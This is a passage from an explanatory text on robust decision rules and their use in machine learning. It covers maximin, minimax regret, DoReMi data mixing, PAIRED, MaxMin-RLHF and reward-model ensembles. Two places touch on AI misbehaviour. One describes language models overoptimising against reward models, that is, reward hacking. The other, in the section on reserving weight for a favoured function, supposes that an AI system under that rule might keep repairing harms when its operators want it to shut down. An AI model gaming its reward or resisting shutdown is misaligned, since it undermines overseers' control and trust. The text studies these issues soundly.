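Most training methods lack this protection, and a group whose loss cannot fall then behaves like the damaged peat bog. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example from robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. The demonstrations in domain A are so erratic that no model can achieve a loss below 0.90 on them. Domain B's loss is 0.60, and training could lower it to 0.20.

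Under the multiplicative rule with η = 1, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35, each round. If the losses don't change, A has 20 times B's weight after ten rounds. Training on A doesn't lower its loss from 0.90, so its weight keeps rising.

Noise can make the worst-case rule choose a worse model, as well as waste effort. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) describes two sources of numbers. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.5. A learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of both means, and its loss on each number is the squared difference between that number and the estimate.

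| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule gives 0.6, although 0.3 is within 0.2 of both means and 0.6 is far from one of them. Even a perfect estimate would have a loss of 0.25 on the random source, and this unavoidable loss determines which source counts as worst. Agarwal and Zhang correct this by using minimax regret, which subtracts each source's lowest achievable loss and gives 0.3.

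They also give a case where the correction does worse. Suppose three models have the following losses on two sources.

| Model | First source | Second source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks model 2, which is 0.01 better than model 3 on the first source but 0.5 worse on the second. Agarwal and Zhang say model 3 is arguably the right choice, and the plain worst-case rule picks it. As with the concrete channel, an unchosen option affects the result, since minimax regret would also pick model 3 if model 1 were removed.

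*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard when there are several data sources and general convex constraints on how they may combine, so no efficient general method is known.

### Using a second model as the standard

For a large neural network, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on each group. DoReMi, a method for choosing how much text from each source a language model should train on, uses a second model's loss instead. It has three steps:

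1. Train a small reference model on an even mixture of the sources.
2. Train another small model, the proxy, with multiplicative weights. Each source's weight rises with its excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Average the weights over the training run, and use them as the mixture for a much larger model.

According to *HAR-DoReMi* (2025), which adapts the method to data from motion sensors, the two small models have 280 million parameters each.

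In the robot example, the reference model's loss is 0.90 on domain A and 0.50 on domain B. The proxy's excess loss is therefore 0 on A and 0.10 on B, so B's weight rises. But the reference model is an imperfect standard, because a loss of 0.20 was achievable on B. If the reference model had learned nothing about B, B could look noisy even though it is learnable. Sima and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reference model competent on every domain.

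A test of how much the subtraction matters used 9,500 recorded demonstrations from seven domains, such as opening doors and inserting pegs. The weights came from models with 15 million trainable parameters and set the training mixture for a robot controller with 50 million. The table gives the percentage of real-robot trials that succeeded.

| Method for choosing the mixture | Average over domains | Worst domain |
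|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 68.4 | 51.4 |
| Worst loss, with nothing subtracted | 72.4 | 54.2 |
| Worst excess loss | 76.2 | 68.5 |
| Worst excess loss, without a term that evens out the weights | 73.8 | 48.7 |

The uncorrected rule still did better than equal shares, so noise did not remove all of its benefit. But most of the gain for the worst domain came from the subtraction. The uncorrected run had 50 per cent more training steps to find the weights, so a lack of training time does not explain why it did worse than the corrected one.

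The last row shows a different problem. Without the evening-out term, nearly all the weight moved to one domain, and the worst domain did worse than it had with equal shares.

Sima and colleagues also used the weights found with the 15-million-parameter models to train a controller with 7 billion parameters. Across the three sizes they tested, the average success rate was 7 to 11 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with equal shares. Finding the weights took 11 hours of processor time whatever the size of the final model, compared with an estimated 192 hours for a search with the 7-billion-parameter model itself.

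### Adversaries that design impossible tasks

The same failure can occur when a program generates the training tasks. Suppose an agent is learning to find its way through mazes built by a second program, which gets a higher reward the lower the agent scores. The second program can maximise its reward by walling off the exit. The agent then scores 0 whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) corrects this by adding a second agent. Its method, PAIRED, rewards the task generator for the difference between the two agents' scores, as in this invented example.

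| Maze | Agent in training | Second agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hard | 3 | 8 | 5 |

A generator that lowers the first agent's score would choose the maze with no exit, while one that raises the difference chooses the hard maze. Once the first agent has learned that maze, the difference disappears and the generator must find a harder one. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way learned more complex behaviour and did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random tasks or against a score-minimising adversary. The second agent has the same weakness as DoReMi's reference model, since a maze that has an exit but that neither agent can solve also gives a difference of 0.

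### Reward models for groups with different preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. If people disagree, a single reward model mostly learns the majority's preferences. In a test with ten majority users for every minority user, such a model correctly predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices but only 42 per cent of the minority's, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

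That test comes from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes learning a separate reward model for each group. Its algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Then, at each step of the language model's training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains for that group alone. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour.

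The first experiment used GPT-2, a small and old language model, on film reviews. In the data, 80 per cent of the users wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Training with one reward model made the reviews positive but too long, while the max-min method made them both positive and short.

The larger experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the human users. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Where the groups are unequal in size, the first is the majority.

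| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten users to one | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |
| One reward model, equal numbers | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| Max-min | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |

Compared with the first row, the minority gains 10 to 15 points and the majority loses nothing. But the max-min method's reward models learned from equal numbers of users, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test questions, differences of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence.

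Chakraborty and colleagues did not compare their method with one that learns separate reward models and averages them, so their results can't separate the effect of taking the minimum from that of recognising that there are two groups.

The choice of zero is also a problem here. In the standard model of such comparisons, the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

e^r(1) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2)),

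where r is the reward. Adding 5 to every reward leaves this probability the same, so people's choices cannot settle where a reward model's zero lies. Yet an extra 5 points for one group could stop it from ever being the worst off.

*MPO* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, considers both the max-min method and fixed weighted sums to have practical limitations and proposes a post-processing method for combining preferences instead.

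### Several guesses at one reward

Reward models can also misjudge what people prefer even when those people agree. A language model trained for long enough against one reward model usually learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and the true quality of its answers starts to fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points and tested, as a safeguard, scoring each answer by the lowest of its five rewards. Suppose a nonsensical answer gets rewards of 9, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and a good answer gets 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3. The nonsensical answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.8, because one model badly overrates it. Scoring by the lowest reward picks the good answer, 2 against 1.

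The program takes the minimum for each answer separately, so its objective is the expected minimum score, not maximin over expected scores. This works better when two reward models overrate different kinds of nonsense. A language model that produced some of each could have a high expected reward under both, as with the coin toss, but not a high expected minimum.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, as their measure of true quality. The reward models they tested had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the language model had 1.4 billion. In some tests, they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

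In one set of experiments, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the reward models picked the best. When the comparisons were accurate, the ensemble improved final quality by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and choosing between the average and the minimum of its scores made little difference. When a quarter were wrong, the improvement was up to about 75 per cent, and quality eventually fell with the average but not with the minimum. Much of the gain therefore comes from having several reward models, and the minimum helps mainly when the data are noisy.

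When the language model was trained directly on the rewards, using the minimum reward reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented overoptimisation with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality suffered.

Coste and colleagues warn that the minimum can lower performance because it is so conservative. It also protects the language model only if at least one reward model does not overrate an answer. Five models trained on the same comparisons may share a mistake, which their minimum will then contain.

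Running several reward models takes more memory and computing time than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by sharing most of the network among the reward models and giving each a separate final layer. In its initial experiments, this worked as well as an ensemble of fully separate models.

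## Rules that limit the pull of the worst function

Maximin lets an imagined opponent put all the weight on the worst function. Several softer rules restrict the opponent. If W is the set of weights the opponent may choose from, they solve

max over x in X of ( min over w in W of Σ w_i E[u_i(x)] ).

Maximin allows any weights that add up to 1, while the averaging rule allows only one set. The crew's problem illustrates the rules between these two. The crew has 12 months, and the original scores are A = 12 + 4a for wildlife, B = 6 + 2b for the harvest and C = c for flood safety.

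### Reserving part of the weight

A blend of the minimum and the average scores each plan by

λ × (lowest score) + (1 − λ) × (plain average).

The opponent controls only a share λ of the weight. The rest is split evenly, so with three functions no weight can fall below (1 − λ)/3.

Suppose the crew starts with all 12 months on wildlife. Moving a month to flood defences raises the lowest score by 1 and lowers the average by 1, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above 1/2. After six such moves, B and C are level at 6. Raising both by another point takes a month and a half from wildlife and lowers the average by 4/3, so it is worthwhile only if λ is above 4/7.

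| Weight on the minimum | Months on A, B, C | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 12, 0, 0 | 60, 6, 0 | 66 |
| Between 1/2 and 4/7 | 6, 0, 6 | 36, 6, 6 | 48 |
| Above 4/7 | 0, 2, 10 | 12, 10, 10 | 32 |

The chooser has to set λ, and a small change in it can move half the budget. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that it is unclear how to choose a suitable value. They blend the minimum with the sum rather than with the average, which moves the crew's two thresholds to 3/4 and 4/5.

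Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, consider the form Σu_i + α × (lowest score), where α is how many points of the total the chooser would give up to raise the lowest score by one. Under this form, the crew's thresholds are 3 and 4. Hooker and Williams still doubt that anyone could justify a particular α.

Once the damaged peat bog is in the family, no value of α makes the blend protect the town. The bog's function, D = −5 + 0.1d, is lowest under every plan, so work on flood defences no longer raises the lowest score. Moving a month from wildlife to the bog raises the lowest score by 0.1 and lowers the total by 3.9. The crew therefore spends the whole year on wildlife unless α is above 39, when it spends the whole year on the bog, and the town stays at 0 in either case.

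A variant reserves weight for one favoured function u, with every function set to zero at the status quo:

max over x of ( ε·E[u(x)] + min over v of E[v(x)] ).

This rule suits the designer of an AI system that should pursue u without doing much harm by any other standard. It can also break the deadlock between the boat owners and the campsite. If a plan adds 1,000 points to u and takes 1 point from the campsite, an ε of 0.01 is enough to approve it. Doing nothing scores 0, so the chosen plan cannot lower any function from the status quo by more than ε times the gain in u.

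The designer must supply both u and ε, and if u can grow without limit, so can the harm. A small ε may do nothing. With wildlife as the favoured function, the crew keeps the maximin plan from the baseline until ε reaches 1/6, then switches to spending the whole year on wildlife. If an AI system later learns that u was wrong, its best next step under the rule may be to repair the functions it has lowered, even though its operators want it to shut down.

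### Capping each weight

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages the worst share of the possible results. For a family of functions, let p_i be the probability that function i is right and s the share to average over. The opponent may then choose any weights that add up to 1 and satisfy

w_i ≤ p_i / s for every i.

If s is 1, the weights must equal the probabilities, and the rule is plain averaging. If s is no larger than the smallest probability, the caps have no effect and the rule is maximin.

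With three equally likely functions and s = 2/3, no weight can exceed 1/2, so the rule maximises the mean of the two lowest scores. The crew's best plan is (3, 9, 0), which scores (24, 24, 0). The mean of the two lowest is 12, compared with 10 for the maximin plan. A month on flood defences would add 1 point to the sum of the two lowest scores, while a month divided between wildlife and the harvest so that their scores rise together would add 4/3. The crew therefore spends no time on flood defences, although the town's score is by far the lowest.

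| Share averaged over | Largest weight allowed | Months on A, B, C | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Above 2/3 | 0, 2, 10 | 12, 10, 10 |
| 1/2 to 7/12 | 4/7 to 2/3 | 0, 3, 9 | 12, 12, 9 |
| 7/12 to 5/6 | 2/5 to 4/7 | 3, 9, 0 | 24, 24, 0 |
| Above 5/6 | Below 2/5 | 12, 0, 0 | 60, 6, 0 |

The maximin plan remains optimal as long as the cap lets the opponent choose the plan's implied weights, (0, 1/3, 2/3). If the cap is below 2/3, the opponent can't put enough weight on flood safety to justify ten months of work on it.

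The caps deal with much of the objection that maximin ignores likelihood. If the authority averages over the worst tenth, a moral view with a one-in-a-million chance of being right can have a weight of at most 1 in 100,000. But the authority now needs the probabilities, and the result still depends heavily on the share it averages over. If it is 90 per cent sure of A and assigns B and C 5 per cent each, averaging over the worst tenth gives (3, 9, 0) again, while averaging over the worst fifth puts the whole year into wildlife.

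*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) combines the cap with a blend in a method called BROIL, for machines that infer a reward function from demonstrations. BROIL starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and balances the expected return against the conditional value at risk. The paper reports better overall performance than an existing maximin method and a risk-neutral one. Finding the distribution takes a lot of computation in complex tasks, because the standard technique repeatedly solves a whole planning problem. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to tasks with continuous states and actions, such as controlling a robot's joints.

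### Charging for extreme weights

A soft minimum lets the opponent choose any weights but charges for moving away from the prior weights p:

min over w of ( Σ w_i E[u_i(x)] + (1/β) Σ w_i log(w_i / p_i) ).

The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when w equals p and grows as the two move apart. The opponent's best reply is to make w_i proportional to p_i·exp(−β E[u_i(x)]). Substituting this back gives the value

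−(1/β) log Σ p_i exp(−β E[u_i(x)]).

*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) describes the same link for training losses. When the prior weights p are equal, leaving them out changes the value by a constant and doesn't affect the choice, so the usual formula is −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βu_i). *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) explains that a penalty of this kind approaches the worst case when its parameter is very large and the plain average when it is close to zero.

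The parameter β sets how fast weight shifts towards low scores. A function's weight doubles for every (log 2)/β points it falls, which is 6.9 points if β is 0.1. For the crew to divide its time among all three functions, a month of work must add the same weighted amount to each, so the weights on wildlife, the harvest and flood safety must be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. This puts the harvest 6.9 points above flood safety, and wildlife 6.9 points above the harvest.

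| β | Months on A, B, C | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12, 0, 0 | 60, 6, 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.05, 3.63, 6.32 | 20.2, 13.3, 6.3 |
| 1 | 0, 2.23, 9.77 | 12, 10.5, 9.8 |

The plan changes gradually with β instead of jumping, even though the returns are constant. The bog also does less damage than under the blend. When β is 0.1, the crew spends no time on it and keeps the same plan for the other three functions, because a fixed term in the sum doesn't affect how the other terms compare.

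The result still depends on where the zero is set. If the adviser had set the bog's starting score below about −17, its weight would be large enough to draw effort again. Duplicate functions also change the result, unless they share one function's prior weight. The effect of a given β depends on the unit of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

The authority should not treat the soft minimum as a guarantee either. According to *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025), the usual formula with β = 1 gives a value at most log K below the true minimum of K numbers. For three functions and a β of 0.1, the gap can be as large as 11 points.

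### Setting a floor

The authority can also decide what score is enough for each function, and then maximise the total among the plans that reach it:

max over x of Σ E[u_i(x)], subject to E[u_i(x)] ≥ f_i for every i.

In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) note that any measure of fairness can be used as a constraint in this way. With a floor of 6 for all three functions, the crew must spend six months on flood defences. The harvest already scores 6, so the other six months go to wildlife. The plan is (6, 0, 6), with scores of (36, 6, 6) and a total of 48.

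The blend could also produce that plan, but a floor can produce plans that the blend skips. A floor of 8 gives (3, 1, 8), with scores of (24, 8, 8) and a total of 40. Under constant returns, no value of λ makes this the blend's only best plan, because if raising the minimum past 6 improves the blended score, raising it all the way to 10 improves it more. A floor also represents something people can discuss, such as the height of flood the town should withstand. Most groups in Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey's income experiments chose a rule of this form.

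The problem is that the rule requires any shortfall to be removed, whatever the loss to the other functions, but treats a point above the floor as worth no more than any other point. It would sacrifice any amount of wildlife to raise flood safety from 5.9 to 6, but not one extra point to raise it from 6 to 6.1. It also ignores how likely each function is to be right, unless the authority sets the floors with that in mind.

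Some floors cannot be met. No plan can bring all three functions above 10, or the bog anywhere near 6, so the authority would have to set a separate floor for the bog. A floor of −5 would take no time, and one of −4 would take ten months.

### Counting the best score as well as the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for choosers who are neither wholly pessimistic nor wholly optimistic. For a family of functions, it scores each plan by

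h × (highest score) + (1 − h) × (lowest score),

where h is the degree of optimism. This falls outside the scheme of a restricted opponent, because an opponent who wants to lower the score would never put weight on the highest one.

If h is above 1/5, the crew spends the whole year on wildlife and the town gets nothing. This happens even when the chooser is fairly pessimistic, with h at 1/4. If h is between 1/7 and 1/5, the crew chooses (6, 0, 6), and if h is below 1/7, it chooses the maximin plan.

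The rule ignores every score between the highest and the lowest, so it would not distinguish (60, 6, 0) from (60, 50, 0). A badly chosen zero point can now distort which score counts as the highest as well as which counts as the lowest. If h is 1/2 and an adviser adds 100 to the harvest score, the harvest score becomes the highest under every plan, so the crew moves from a full year on wildlife to a full year on the harvest.

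### Multiplying the gains

The product of gains measures each function from a baseline score d_i and maximises

(E[u_1(x)] − d_1) × (E[u_2(x)] − d_2) × … × (E[u_n(x)] − d_n).

Economists call the result the Nash bargaining solution, and it is also known as proportional fairness. Bertsimas and colleagues compared its loss of total utility with that of maximin. With the baseline at no effort, the crew's product is 4a × 2b × c = 8abc, which is largest at (4, 4, 4). The returns appear only in the factor 8, which is the same for every plan. Measuring flood safety in half points would double every plan's product and leave the choice unchanged.

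The authority therefore doesn't need to compare a point for wildlife with a point for flood safety, but it does have to supply the baseline. If it used the original zeros, the crew's plan would be (3, 3, 6) instead. Chen and Hooker warn that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair result. They also question Nash's own derivation, which assumes that comparisons between different people's scores carry no information. This assumption arguably rules out the comparisons we need to judge whether a result is fair.

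Functions that can't improve remain a problem. If the bog is beyond repair, its gain is zero, so every plan has a product of zero. If the bog responds slightly, it gets a quarter of the year, as under range normalisation. The rule also normally excludes any plan that leaves a function below its baseline, such as one that raises the river by a centimetre and so makes the campsite's gain negative.

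The product belongs to a family called alpha fairness. If g_i is the gain on function i, the rule maximises

Σ g_i^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log g_i when α = 1.

An α of 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the product, and very large values approach maximin from the baseline. (This α is not the multiplier on the minimum in the blend.) The crew's plan is about (6.9, 3.4, 1.7) when α is 1/2 and (2.7, 3.8, 5.4) when it is 2. Chen and Hooker show that a one-point rise for the lower of two parties can make up for a loss of (g_j/g_i)^α points for the higher. When α is 2, a party whose gain is three times the other's could lose 9 points for every point the other gains. The formula describes the trade-off exactly, but Chen and Hooker see no independent way to choose α for a given application. The choice of unit also matters again unless α is 1.

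### Switching rules at a threshold

Hooker and Williams want a parameter that people can understand without reference to the formula. Their rule maximises the lower of two people's scores unless the gap between them becomes too large, and then maximises the sum. With a threshold Δ, the value of a result is

- u_1 + u_2, if the gap is at least Δ
- 2 × (lower score) + Δ, if it is smaller.

The added Δ makes the two formulas agree where the gap equals Δ. Suppose a hospital has two patients, one much harder to treat than the other, and can achieve any one of three results.

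| Patients' scores | Value if Δ = 10 | Value if Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 8 and 25 | 33 | 36 |
| 5 and 30 | 35 | 35 |

With Δ at 10, the hospital chooses the last result, which has the highest sum, and with Δ at 20 it chooses equal scores. Hooker and Williams accept that setting Δ is a matter of judgement. They suggest showing the people concerned what several values would lead to in typical cases, then adopting the value whose results those people prefer. The same Δ then applies to every later decision, so nobody has to renegotiate the compromise.

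For n people, with m as the lowest score, the value becomes

(n − 1)Δ + n·m + Σ max(0, u_i − m − Δ).

A threshold rule adds up everyone's scores but counts anyone within Δ of the worst-off person as having that person's score, apart from a constant that keeps the formula continuous. With the river functions, the crew spends the whole year on wildlife if Δ is below 30 and follows the maximin plan if Δ is above 30. No value of Δ gives a plan in between. The authority can therefore use the threshold to limit what it sacrifices for the worst function, but in this example only by switching to a plan that abandons that function entirely.

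Chen and Hooker identify another weakness in the formula. If Δ is 3 and the worst-off person scores 0, the scores of two others can vary between 0 and 3 without changing the value. A transfer to someone worse off can even lower the value. Scores of (0, 2, 5) have a value of 8, but moving a point from the third person to the second gives (0, 3, 4), which has a value of 7.

Their remedy is to apply a series of formulas. The original one determines the lowest score, the next gives priority to the second-lowest, and so on until the scores pass the threshold. This combines the sum with leximin instead of maximin, so the other disadvantaged people also count. In tests on health care and emergency shelter placement, solving for each value of Δ took between a fraction of a second and 18 seconds.

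A threshold can also work in the opposite direction. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of the field, describes a rule that starts with the sum and brings in maximin only when inequality becomes too great. One way to write it is

Σ min(u_i, m + Δ),

so that points more than Δ above the lowest score add nothing. With Δ at 10, the crew's plan is (1, 5, 6), for scores of (16, 16, 6). This is a more moderate plan than either result of the other threshold rule. But adding the bog, which starts at −5, lowers the ceiling on the other scores to about 5. The crew then spends 5.6 months on flood defences and 6.4 on the bog, which rises by only 0.6 points. The review notes that both kinds of threshold can neglect disadvantaged people who are not the very worst off.

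### Keeping the opponent near a central guess

Preference robust optimisation guards against every utility function that fits a person's answers, including some that may be far from their real preferences. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, by Zhang, Guo, Sim and Xu, limits how far the worst case can move from a central estimate.

The method describes a utility function by its increments, the amounts it rises between one sum of money and the next. The person's answers limit which increments are possible, and the method uses the analytic centre of the permitted region, a point well inside it, as the estimate. It then calculates how far each increment could lie above or below the estimate, and reduces those distances in one of two ways.

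- In the first scheme, the adviser supplies a number Γ. The opponent may use the full range for Γ of the increments and must leave the others at the central estimate. If Γ equals the number of increments, the method is ordinary maximin.
- In the second, the adviser supplies a number γ between 0 and 1. The opponent receives the allowances 1, 2^(γ−1), 3^(γ−1) and so on, as fractions of the full range, and assigns them to the increments where they do the most damage. If γ is 1, every allowance is 1 and the method is again maximin. With nine increments and γ at 0.5, the allowances fall from 1 to about 0.33.

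Either scheme can exclude the person's true utility function. In the earlier example, a person's answers put the utility of $50 between 0.5 and 0.8, and full maximin picked a 60 per cent chance of $100 over a sure $50. Suppose the central estimate is 0.65 and the opponent may move only a quarter of the way from it to either end. The lowest value is then about 0.61, so the method recommends the sure $50. If her true utility for $50 is 0.52, which is below that calculated minimum, she would have been better off with the gamble. Zhang and colleagues say the second scheme reduces this risk because it tightens the ranges more gradually, but the risk remains.

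They tested the method on an investor dividing money among ten financial indices. They specified the investor's utility function themselves and used it to answer the questions, so they could compare the recommended portfolios with the best ones under that function. Within the data used to build the portfolios, the guaranteed value fell roughly linearly as γ rose under the second scheme. A lower γ gives a smaller family of utility functions, whose minimum is always at least as high, so a higher guaranteed value at a low γ is not evidence of a better portfolio.

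The test on later data is more informative. Zhang and colleagues used 24 months of returns to choose each portfolio, recorded its result in the following month, and moved forward a month at a time from January 2017 to December 2019. After 50 questions, the investor's accumulated wealth stayed close to the benchmark for two S-shaped utility functions, whatever the value of γ. For a concave function, which represents an investor who always dislikes risk, wealth stayed fairly close to the benchmark with γ at 0.1 or 0.5 but differed noticeably under full maximin. Limiting the portfolio's variance reduced the difference.

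The softening mattered less with better questions. With 30 questions, portfolios based on an older questioning scheme were more sensitive to γ than those based on the new questions, because the new answers left fewer harmful utility functions possible. When the older scheme had information only about how steep the utility function could be, full maximin led to lower wealth, while γ values of 0.1 and 0.5 gave much steadier results.

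These results cover only 36 months and one set of indices, including several that investors can't buy directly, such as Treasury yields and a volatility index. Accumulated wealth is also an indirect measure of success for someone who dislikes risk. The test supports reducing the worst-case allowance when few answers are available, but it doesn't identify a value of γ that would suit other decisions.
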